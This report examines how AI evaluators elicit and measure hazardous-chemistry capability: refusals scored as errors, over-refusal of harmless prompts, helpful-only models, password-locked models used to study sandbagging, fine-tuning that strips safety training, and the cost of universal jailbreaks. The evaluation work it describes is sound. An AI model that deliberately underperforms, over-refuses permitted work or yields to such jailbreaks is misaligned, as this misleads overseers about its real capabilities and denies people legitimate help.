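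ChemDIRT's own setup may hide some of the models' ability. Inae and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, or 256 for models that show their reasoning, which is a twentieth of what Jiang and colleagues allowed reasoning models in SOSBench. The limit appears to have affected one result. When the models had to calculate the weights of 100 molecules, GPT-5.6-Luna was wrong by an average of 35 units and Claude Sonnet 5 by 348. Claude's relative error was about 97%, so most of its recorded answers must have been close to zero.

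A model that balances equations correctly 88% of the time can very likely add up atomic weights. The limit probably cut off its working, and the scoring software picked up a number from the middle of the sum. Reading a few of the answers would show whether this happened.

### Refusals counted as wrong answers

A capability test usually gives no marks for a refusal. If a model declines a share d of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, then

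measured accuracy = (1 − d) × a

Grok 4.1 declined 89% of Zhu and colleagues' biology questions and scored 9% overall, but it was right on about 82% of the questions it answered (9 of every 11). It might have scored below 82% if it had answered every question, since the ones it answered may have been easier.

The problem varies greatly between models. *RefusalBench* measures refusals of biological research prompts. Among nine models that refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, the refusal rate for harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. If two models with those refusal rates each got 80% of their answered questions right, they would score 78% and 7% with refusals counted as wrong. No comparable figures exist for the chemistry tests in which this matters most, but the same calculation would apply.

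Sorting answers into finer categories helps separate refusal from ignorance. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) uses five categories: a clean refusal, a produced answer, a partial disclosure, a failure to identify the target molecule, and a misidentified target. In a partial disclosure, the model reveals relevant chemistry before it refuses or a provider's safety filter cuts the answer short. The evaluators calculate the refusal rate only from clean refusals and produced answers. This excludes cases where the model didn't recognise the molecule and so had no particular reason to refuse. They also ran some models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which lets them check whether a model recognises more molecules when it thinks for longer.

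Evaluators can also test the same skills on chemistry that nobody would want to withhold. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced such a test, MedChemBench, in November 2026. It covers reading molecular structures, interpreting experimental results and choosing which compounds to test next. A model that does well on MedChemBench but badly on a test of hazardous chemistry may be refusing or holding back, or it may have learned less about hazardous compounds.

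### Better prompts, tools and more computation

The smallest fix for a weak test setup is to improve the prompt. An evaluator can explain the answer format, ask the model to reason step by step, or include a few worked examples. If two worked examples raise the score sharply, the model had probably misunderstood the task, since two examples can't teach it much chemistry.

Even a seemingly irrelevant detail in a prompt may lower a model's score. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. A model could therefore score lower when an evaluator poses as a novice to make the test realistic than when an expert asks the same questions.

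Tools and extra computation can raise a model's score. A chemical database can supply a missing fact, and a program can catch an invalid line of SMILES. With more computation, the model can work for longer or write several answers and choose the best. GPT-5.2's accuracy on science questions rose from 62% to 76% inside the STELLA harness, so the base score understated what the model could do with more support. A harness can also lower the score, as DrugAgent did, so adding software doesn't always improve elicitation.

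The UK government's AI Security Institute has turned these remedies into a checklist. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. That is a large effect to miss, and the institute found that methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. Its checklist has three parts:

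- **Scientific rigour.** Researchers set a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test questions from leaking into the material that they use to develop the prompts.
- **Knowledge sharing.** They report results in a consistent format, including techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.
- **Craftsmanship.** They look for glaring failures and fix them, make sure that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help.

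The craftsmanship part of the checklist would probably have caught Claude Sonnet 5's failure on molecular weights, because experienced testers investigate failures that glaring. The institute admits that some of this craft is intuitive and treats that part as a set of evolving norms.

The rule about leakage guards against the opposite mistake, overstating what the model knows. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions, each with an expected score of 50%. If the scores vary independently, the highest score will be about 59% by chance. The evaluator can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring its score on another.

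The institute also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A score from an elaborate multi-agent system may be a fair estimate of what a well-funded group could achieve but much too high for a lone amateur. How much elicitation is enough therefore depends partly on which attacker the evaluator has in mind.

### Getting past refusals without spoiling the answer

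Better prompts and tools can't reveal what a model knows if it still refuses to answer. Adversarial wording may get an answer, but the answer tends to be worse, as Han and colleagues found when they reworded synthesis requests. The model may lose track of the question because it has to interpret a disguised request or play a role while working on the chemistry, or it may give a deliberately vague reply. Nobody has established which of these explains the drop in quality.

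Suppose a model would answer 80% of a set of questions correctly if it attempted them all, but it refuses 80% of them. Its measured accuracy is 0.2 × 80%, or 16%. Adversarial wording reduces refusals to 10% but also reduces accuracy on the answered questions to 50%, so measured accuracy rises to 0.9 × 50%, or 45%. Because the score almost triples, the evaluator may conclude that it now reflects the model's real ability, but it is still 35 points too low.

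The evaluator can estimate how much the wording lowers answer quality by using it on harmless chemistry questions that the model answers willingly. If accuracy on those falls from 80% to 50%, the drop on hazardous questions may also be about 30 points. Lee and colleagues' science questions gave a similar estimate for harnesses, and GPT-5.2's poor result inside DrugAgent is a reason not to use that harness as a capability test. A safeguard evaluation doesn't need to correct for the lower quality, because a real attacker who used the same wording would get the same poor answer.

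For internal capability tests, a developer can train a "helpful-only" version of a model to follow instructions without refusing. The evaluator can then ask a hazardous question plainly, without a disguise that might confuse the model, so a wrong answer is much more likely to mean that the model doesn't know.

Helpful-only models also have limits. Outside evaluators can use one only if the developer gives them access. It also differs slightly from the model on sale, and it may lack some of that model's skills if the developer made it from an early version. Removing refusals also doesn't fix an unclear prompt or supply a missing database.

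If a model's weights are public, outsiders can roughly recreate a version without safety training. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning might also make the model worse at chemistry, so an evaluator should check its accuracy on harmless chemistry questions before and after.

### Fine-tuning and password-locked models

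Fine-tuning on the task itself is the strongest of these remedies, and the only one aimed at sandbagging, where a model can answer but doesn't try. How well it works is hard to measure on ordinary models, because nobody knows how much ability is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this in 2024 by using models in which they had deliberately hidden a known amount of ability.

A password-locked model performs well when a problem includes a password and badly when it doesn't. It learns to do this by training on a strong model's answers to problems with the password and a much weaker model's answers to similar problems without it. For coding, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer like Pythia-1B, a far less capable model, when the password was missing.

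The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. They tested coding, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU. The outcome depended on what they had to train with:

| Available for fine-tuning | What happened |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, written out at length | One example often recovered most of the hidden ability |
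| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Recovery took a few hundred examples |
| Answers from a weaker model, often wrong | The locked model overtook the weaker one but often stayed far below its own hidden level |
| No answers, only a verdict of right or wrong on each attempt | Most of the ability returned in coding and code criticism, but training worked poorly in mathematics, where the model almost never stumbled on a right answer |
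| Correct answers from one locked subject | Other locked subjects usually recovered too, even when they had different passwords |
| Correct answers from a subject that was never locked | Little changed |

A single example is too little to teach a model to program, so the jump in coding performance shows that the model already had the ability. With hundreds of examples, it is harder to tell whether the training uncovered the ability or taught it. The lock was also somewhat fragile, because fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly raised the score in two of the four tasks.

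The failures matter most for hazardous chemistry. Correct answers have to come from experts, who are scarce, and each answer may itself be dangerous. Using an older model's answers is easier but less reliable. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic did this when it tested Claude 3 for CBRN capabilities, and that their own results weaken the conclusions of such tests. Training on verdicts alone requires a grader who can recognise working chemistry, which model judges can't yet do reliably.

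As a shortcut, evaluators could fine-tune the model on harmless chemistry and hope that this also brings out what it knows about dangerous chemistry. The results suggest that this would work if the model were holding back on chemistry in general. If it were holding back only on weapons, it would already be answering harmless chemistry questions without holding back, and training on them might do very little.

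None of these older experiments tested hazardous chemistry, although MMLU includes some ordinary chemistry questions. They used small models with a simple lock that the researchers had installed. A model that learned to underperform in some other way might do so in more complicated circumstances and be harder to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on tiny models trained from scratch with the lock in place. Those models did unlock, but they needed two to four times as much data as models locked after training. The researchers did not model a developer who deliberately tries to defeat fine-tuning.

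Fine-tuning can't show what a model would achieve with tools, so an evaluator who relies on fine-tuning alone may still report too low a score. If a model's weights are public, the capability that fine-tuning adds is part of the risk, because any user can fine-tune the model too. Users who can reach a model only through a chat window usually can't fine-tune it, and when they can't, the fine-tuned score overstates what they could get from the model.

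### DualChem

DualChem, the newest large test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, shows how much these details matter. Scale AI published it in October 2026 with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US standards institute NIST. Experts wrote its 600 questions on molecular design, synthesis, purification and related subjects, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in training, which would inflate their scores.

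Scale AI tested more than 30 models. They averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. In her announcement, Sehwag does not say what prompts the models received, whether they had tools, or whether a refusal counted as a wrong answer. The safest reading is that the best model can answer about two-thirds of such questions, and possibly more with better elicitation.

Refusals probably account for only part of the shortfall. The models often recognised that a question had a dangerous use, but in most cases they still gave a substantive answer. Sehwag told FedScoop that this result surprised her most. She had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A few of the 30 models could still have refused often and scored badly for that reason, which the average would not show.

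DualChem also tested people. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. This 16-point gain directly measures uplift, but its meaning depends on whether the unaided participants could search the internet, which Sehwag doesn't specify.

The assisted participants scored slightly below the average model working alone, and 19 points below the best one. Any who had one of the better models would have scored higher by copying its answers. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* similarly found that models working alone often outperformed novices who used a model, although those novices outperformed novices who had only the internet. Assisted people may score lower than the models because they ask poor questions, or because they distrust a correct answer and replace it with their own.

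An uplift study can therefore under-elicit a model too, if its participants don't know how to use the model well. Their 48% may be a fair estimate for people of similar skill who are new to the model, but it is likely too low for someone who has learned to use it well.

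## How much effort should an evaluator spend?

An evaluator can nearly always raise a model's score a little further with another prompt, tool or round of fine-tuning, so an evaluation has no natural stopping point. The right amount of effort depends on the decision the result will inform. The evaluator can test the product as ordinary users encounter it, match the effort of a plausible attacker, or remove the safeguards and look for an upper bound on what the model can do.

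### The product as ordinary users meet it

An evaluator who follows this standard leaves the filters on, keeps the default settings and asks questions as a customer would. The argument for this standard is that the test resembles real use. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union recommend that outside evaluators keep test conditions as close as practical to real use. A university choosing a chemistry assistant for its students needs this kind of result, as does a developer who has just changed a system prompt and wants to know whether the product now refuses less often.

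The standard still calls for some elicitation. Ordinary users reword a question when the first answer is poor, so a test that uses only one clumsy prompt would understate what they get from the model.

But ordinary users are not the people who worry chemical-safety evaluators most. xAI aims to deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. That target means little without a stated level of effort. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 on its own would have met it under direct requests, with a rate of 2%, but missed it under the adaptive attack, with a rate of 56%.

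### The effort of a plausible attacker

Here the evaluator decides who the attacker is, estimates that person's skill, money and time, and puts in about as much effort. The argument is that the risk depends on what attackers will actually do, so a weakness that only a much stronger team could find matters less. The result helps a developer decide whether a product's safeguards are good enough for release.

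In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends that evaluators testing a model's capabilities look for the score it could reach with enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". The enhancement may be fine-tuning, better prompts or more computation. DeepMind also recommends running these tests on models without safeguards.

DeepMind gives three reasons for taking elicitation seriously:

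- Anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.
- Somebody may discover a better technique after release. In one cybersecurity benchmark, researchers improved a model's performance by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other methods.
- Active elicitation can expose a model that someone has altered to fail its tests.

DeepMind acknowledges that there is no clear point at which an evaluator has done enough, because some further improvement is always possible. A cautious developer could put in more and better work than any attacker would, but DeepMind thinks this is "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort". It leaves open how much effort is right.

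DeepMind's objection to extra effort is reasonable for a single attacker, but a popular model may have many. If each of 200 attackers has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. An evaluator who matched the effort of one attacker would have a 99% chance of finding nothing. Some effort beyond that of a typical attacker is therefore worth the money, especially if a successful attacker is likely to share the method.

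An evaluator may also have only a few weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends comparing the testers' expertise, resources and time with an attacker's, and making up any shortfall. A developer can give the testers more access to the model than an attacker would have, or divide a hard task into smaller ones. The testers should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker could find out. If a gap remains, the evaluator should allow for it when interpreting the result.

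### An upper bound without safeguards

An evaluator who wants an upper bound on what a model can do uses a helpful-only version and gives it whatever tools, training and computation might help. If the model still can't do the task, stealing it or bypassing its safeguards shouldn't make it dangerous. This kind of test helps a developer decide whether the model needs strong safeguards.

A high score without safeguards is weak evidence of how dangerous the protected product is. The term "upper bound" is also optimistic because, as *Safety Cases* (2024) points out, it is easier for a developer to show that a model has a dangerous capability than to show that it lacks one.

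Comparing several models under this standard may be unfair if they all get the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one may not suit another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way. It allows them to vary the prompts to find out what each model can do, so equal effort may mean using different prompts.

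Evaluators have more reason to look for an upper bound when a model's weights are published. A plausible attacker will then have already removed the filters and refusals, so matching that attacker's effort leads to almost the same test as looking for an upper bound. The developer also can't withdraw the copies if somebody finds a better technique a year later. With a hosted model, the developer can still add a filter or take the model offline, so an underestimate is easier to correct.

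Even for open-weight models, the evaluator does not have to assume that attackers can put in unlimited effort. Removing refusals takes little effort, but teaching a model chemistry it doesn't know takes good data and expertise, which many attackers lack.

### Justifying the effort in a safety case

A developer who claims to have tried hard enough has to persuade other people. One way is to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It aims to show that a model is harmless even without safeguards because it lacks the necessary ability.

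The argument starts with specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to include the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. The developer then chooses safe test tasks that need similar skills, sets a score that would cause concern, and shows that the model scores below it. The argument also needs evidence that the low score does not come from a weak test or from a model that deliberately underperforms.

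In the template, the required effort depends on the attacker in the scenario. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unskilled attacker, while a skilled one calls for more. The strictest level is state-of-the-art elicitation, which usually includes tools, agent software and fine-tuning as well as better prompts. At every level, Goemans and colleagues want developers to document the process and submit the report for independent review, along with transcripts of individual runs. The transcripts would show whether the model failed because a tool crashed, which a reviewer can't tell from the final score alone.

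Even with independent review, an evaluator may underestimate how much others could improve the model. A government might hold private training data that would improve it more than anything available to the evaluator, and people who discover better techniques may keep them secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that a moderate improvement after release would still leave the model below a dangerous level. They also expect safety cases for open models to cover a longer period, since nobody can effectively take such a model offline.

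The template would be harder to use for chemistry. Its test tasks are computer-security exercises in which the model either finds a hidden piece of text or doesn't, so a program can score thousands of attempts. Experts have to grade chemistry answers, which is slow and makes every round of elicitation more expensive.

### A fixed rule for measuring uplift

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, match a plausible attacker by recruiting people with similar knowledge. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, wanted a rule for deciding whether a model gives non-experts "material uplift" in planning a CBRN attack. Their procedure has six main steps:

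1. **Choose the participants.** They need some relevant training, but not much. For chemistry, they must have passed at least one college-level course and must not have completed a major or minor in the subject. The researchers exclude complete beginners, who probably couldn't act on the answers, and experts, who may not need the model.
2. **Set the task.** Each participant takes the role of an imaginary attacker with a limited budget and writes a plan with fixed stages. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios all involve at least 100 casualties. Nobody carries out any part of a plan.
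3. **Form three groups.** Group A writes a plan without the model on the first day and revises it with the model on the second. Group B only writes a plan without the model, and Group C only writes one with it. People without the model can use an ordinary search engine.
4. **Grade the plans blind.** At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or security score each plan without knowing whether a model helped. Another expert joins if their scores are far apart.
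5. **Make two comparisons.** Generative uplift is the difference between Group C's plans and the first-day plans of Groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is the improvement in Group A's plans from the first day to the second.
6. **Apply a double test.** An improvement must be statistically significant after a correction for making many comparisons, and it must be at least 10% of the measure's range. At least one measure must pass both tests for both kinds of uplift.

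On a measure scored from 0 to 100%, for example, the model would have to add at least 10 points in each comparison. A model that added 25 points to plans written from scratch but only 4 to revised plans would not count as giving material uplift on that measure.

Three supporting criteria also apply to the plans that people wrote with the model. Experts must rate the instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases, more than 70% of plans must involve technical instructions from the model, and the estimated chances of success must exceed benchmarks based on past attacks. The researchers declare overall uplift only if a model meets all three as well as the main criterion.

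They tried the framework on an unreleased model with 527 participants. The results in the four domains were:

| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Met all the success benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | No |
| Biological | No | 19% | No |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | No |

The chemical result shows why answer quality is a poor substitute for measuring uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of cases, the highest share of the four, yet the model did not improve the plans enough to pass the double test. Participants with a search engine may have found much of the same information, or those with the model may have been unable to use its advice well. The model did help people revise the non-scientific parts of their chemical plans, by an amount close to the threshold.

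A finding of "no material uplift" is consistent with a small uplift. The chemical comparison for plans written from scratch had 45 people with the model and 92 without. Groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Smaller effects are harder to detect, and the correction for multiple comparisons makes them harder still.

Requiring both kinds of uplift reduces false alarms, but it also makes the rule less sensitive, since a real attacker needs only one kind of help. Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds can move in opposite directions. When they describe the radiological result, they mention only generative uplift, even though the rule requires both.

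A low success rate in past attacks should not make it easier for a domain to count as dangerous, but the success benchmarks have that effect. In about 55% of the past chemical plots in the researchers' database, the attackers went on to use a chemical agent, so the benchmark for delivering a chemical weapon was 55%. The radiological benchmark was only 7%. The chemical plans scored 11% and missed their benchmark, while the radiological plans scored 23% and passed. The chemical plans would also have passed with the radiological benchmarks. The overall verdict would have been the same, because the chemical plans had already failed the main test.

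Participants had six hours on the first day and four on the second, while a real attacker might spend weeks or months. The researchers partly allowed for this by telling graders not to penalise brief notes if the writer could clearly have added the detail. But this adjustment can't show what people would have learned from the model with another month of practice.

After the radiological result, Amazon's developers added training data aimed at the problem and updated the content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model then stayed below the thresholds in a new test, but they give no figures for it.

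### Effort measured in dollars

Hours of work are hard to compare between a novice and an expert, or between a person and an automated search. In July 2026 FAR.AI measured effort in money instead, by estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques automatically. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, in domains that included chemical weapons. The results were:

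| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

The expert-guided search used half as many attacks as the random search but found six times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 13 times as many for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who reports only the number of attacks therefore leaves out expertise, which also has a large effect on the result.

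The imaginary attacker in Gupta and colleagues' chemical scenario had $7,500 for everything, which would easily cover the search on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro but not a $14,200 search on the other two. This is only a rough comparison, because FAR.AI assumed in its estimates that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The estimates also don't measure whether the answers would be useful to an attacker.

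The price of an attack also depends on the domain. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, while an attack on cybersecurity alone cost $24. FAR.AI does not give a separate price for chemistry there.

### What a failed search proves

In FAR.AI's tests, one working attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed search shows only that this method did not find one. FAR.AI held back some attacks and left out more complex ones that adapt to the model's replies, and it says that surviving its tests does not certify a model as secure.

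Even for the attacks that FAR.AI did try, luck matters. Suppose the attacks are independent and a search needs to spend m dollars on average to find one that works. The chance of spending S dollars without finding any is then about

e^(−S/m)

If the average cost is $14,200, a search costing $14,200 will fail about 37% of the time. If the average is about $4,700, the same search will fail about 5% of the time. So if $14,200 is what the failed search cost, it shows only that the average exceeds about $4,700, at the usual 95% confidence level. FAR.AI may have calculated its estimate differently. Either figure is far above the prices for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two pairs of models.

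A failed search for a capability has the same limits, because 1,000 attempts may all share one flaw. Several failed searches with different methods are better evidence that the model lacks the capability than one long search, because they are less likely to all share a flaw.

### When to stop

The easiest rule is to stop when a fixed budget runs out, but then a low score may only mean that the budget was too small. Goemans and colleagues instead propose that evaluators keep improving the prompts, training and agent software until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large improvement.

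When more effort barely raises a model's score, the evaluator has got most of what one approach can offer, but a different approach may start from a higher score. Suppose a model scores 20% after one day of elicitation, 38% after two, 47% after four, 50% after eight and 51% after sixteen. A rule that stops when a doubling of effort adds less than two points would end the test there, since the last doubling added only one. But giving the model a chemical database might raise the score to 70% the next day.

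An evaluator who kept running only the adaptive attack on GPT-5.5 might have seen a long plateau near 2%, although the fixed rewording reached 26%. A sensible stopping rule would therefore require results to plateau under several quite different methods.

In a small test, a flat stretch in the score may also be due to chance. Repeating the runs or adding more requests would show whether the score has really stopped rising.

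Sometimes the evaluator can stop much earlier. If a model has already passed the score at which the developer must add safeguards, more elicitation won't change the decision to add them. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are unclear or indicate a possible risk. This saves the most thorough work for models that might be dangerous. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, which matters to outside evaluators with little money.

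A developer who hopes for a low score has a reason to stop testing the first time the score levels off. Choosing the stopping rule before the test makes this harder. The International Network also recommends recording every change to the test, the reason for it and its effect on the result, so that a reviewer can see whether the evaluator stopped too soon.

Better techniques may appear after the evaluator stops, so NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety that is larger for more severe or less certain risks. DeepMind similarly describes setting a warning score below the real threshold, so that the developer has time to prepare safeguards.

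### What the rules require

Seven of the twelve company policies in METR's comparison include a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. The official texts and company policies differ in how they define enough effort.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the strictest general standard. Developers who sign it promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, using techniques such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting the model's tools and computation. The required effort therefore depends on the best current methods, regardless of who the attacker may be.

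NIST's draft guidelines from January 2025, which it describes as voluntary, advise developers to maximise performance on the test tasks by adjusting prompts, adding software and fine-tuning. For safeguard tests, NIST recommends considering every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited connection up to the weights themselves. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a separate draft about automated tests.

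In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says its testers should put in enough effort to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get from the model. The testers use the most capable settings, the best available agent software and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability, because elicitation techniques keep improving.

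The EU and OpenAI standards would often lead to similar tests, but they differ for the least and most capable attackers. A state-of-the-art test uses more effort than a novice attacker could manage, and may use less than a government with secret methods and data could.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the version in METR's comparison, took a position close to OpenAI's. Researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model, even with enough resources to represent a realistic attacker. They had to test without safety training that might hide a capability, and to do at least basic fine-tuning. Anthropic also promised a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of better elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model had not changed. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, so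 these commitments may no longer apply in the same form.

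## How should results from several conditions be reported?

Readers can judge whether an evaluator tried hard enough only if the published report describes the test setup. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what that description should contain. It lists 28 criteria for how AI developers report chemical and biological benchmarks when they release a model. They revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

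The criteria cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. For each criterion, a report gets one point for full disclosure, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a link to the paper that introduced a benchmark earns no credit.

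The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer who runs a poor test but describes it fully can get a perfect score.

### What a report must disclose under STREAM

Six of the 28 criteria, three on elicitation and three on performance, deal with the effects of the test setup:

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether its safeguards were complete | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of how those differ in capability from the released one |
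| Safeguards | Which safeguards were on, and whether the evaluators tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation techniques | The prompting, the sampling method, and any tools or agent software | Details such as example prompts, fine-tuning data, length limits and temperature |
| Summary statistics | The most suitable figures, usually the mean and the maximum | The reason for choosing them |
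| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The number of runs |
| Alternative conditions | Results under major variations of the setup, or a statement that there were none | The figures for each variation, or the reason for having none |

The last criterion matters most for comparing setups, but a developer can get full credit by testing one condition and explaining why. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that anybody varied the setup. Changing only the sampling method is usually not enough, however, because McCaslin and colleagues want variations that bear on safety, such as different safeguards or tools.

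McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The version without safeguards doesn't always score higher. They mention two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model did better with its safeguards, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable.

One example meant to illustrate good reporting of alternative conditions uses made-up results for an imaginary model. The model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with additional agent software, and 63.7% with that software, a higher resource limit and the best of five answers. The last step changes two things, so a reader can't tell how much of the 11-point rise comes from the extra resources and how much from picking the best answer. Adding a row with only one of the two changes would solve this.

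The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks but does not fully cover uplift studies or red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. An evaluator using it for a safeguard evaluation therefore has to add items, such as a test for over-refusal.

### How three model reports scored

Two months later, three of the standard's authors used it to grade existing reports. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They graded each benchmark separately and counted the criteria that its description met at least partly:

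| Model report | Benchmark | Applicable criteria met, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-described benchmark | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-described benchmarks | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one benchmark description in the three reports met the criterion fully or partly, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. None of the reports met any of the other seven criteria, which included a detailed account of elicitation, an example question, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

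Testing under a single condition can hide a difference between models, as in one of Reed and colleagues' examples. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test in a format where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling. The two sets of questions also differed slightly, but that is unlikely to explain why a gap appeared.

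Reed and colleagues also added human expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, which had none. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on three others. On the virology test, however, the model took an easier format than the experts did. This is the same mistake as comparing a harness under attack with a base model under direct requests, and it makes the model look better than it was.

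The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so typical practice was probably worse. All three came out before STREAM existed, and nearly all their benchmarks concerned biology. Only WMDP, in Gemini's report, had a set of chemistry questions. Reed and colleagues admit that others could reasonably disagree with some of their grades. To limit this, two of them graded most benchmarks independently before all three of them discussed the results, and they invited the companies to object.

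These grades can't be assumed to apply to the system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with a model) for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports are becoming more detailed, and they recommend repeating the grading for new releases.

Readers of a newer card's chemistry results should look for the model version, filters, number of refusals, tools and number of tries. Without these details, a low score could come from missing knowledge, refusals or a weak setup.

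### Building a report step by step

Lee and colleagues have published enough data to write a fuller report on GPT-5.5, both alone and inside the ChemToolAgent harness. Such a report takes seven steps.

1. **Fix the conditions in advance.** Before seeing any results, the evaluator writes down the requests, setups, prompting conditions, number of attempts and judge, and gives a dated copy to somebody outside the team. Conditions that the evaluator thinks of later can still go into the report, marked as additions. The plan should spell out each condition, because a benchmark's name does not identify it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* describes two ways of running that benchmark. The HELM Safety leaderboard submits the requests directly, while the original evaluation wraps them in 16 attack methods and uses a different judge. Two HarmBench scores for the same model may therefore measure quite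 different things.

2. **Give each setup its own rows and each condition a column.** The base model is one of the setups. An empty cell then reveals a combination that nobody tested, which a list of selected results would hide.

3. **Put the absolute attack success rate (ASR) beside the difference from the matched baseline.** The absolute rate describes how the finished system behaves, and the difference describes what the harness changed.

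4. **Add the refusal rate.** It helps a reader tell a model that declines from one that tries and fails.

5. **Give the counts, the intervals and the number of attempts.** Without these, a reader can't judge how precise a rate is or compare it with a rate from another test.

6. **Check the judge against experts.** In the example that McCaslin and colleagues made up, three experts regrade a random tenth of the answers. This would work badly when harmful answers are rare. GPT-5.5 on its own gave five harmful answers in 150 to direct requests, and a random sample of 15 would miss all five about 59% of the time. It is better to sample separately from the answers that the judge called harmful and those it called harmless, and to do so for each setup.

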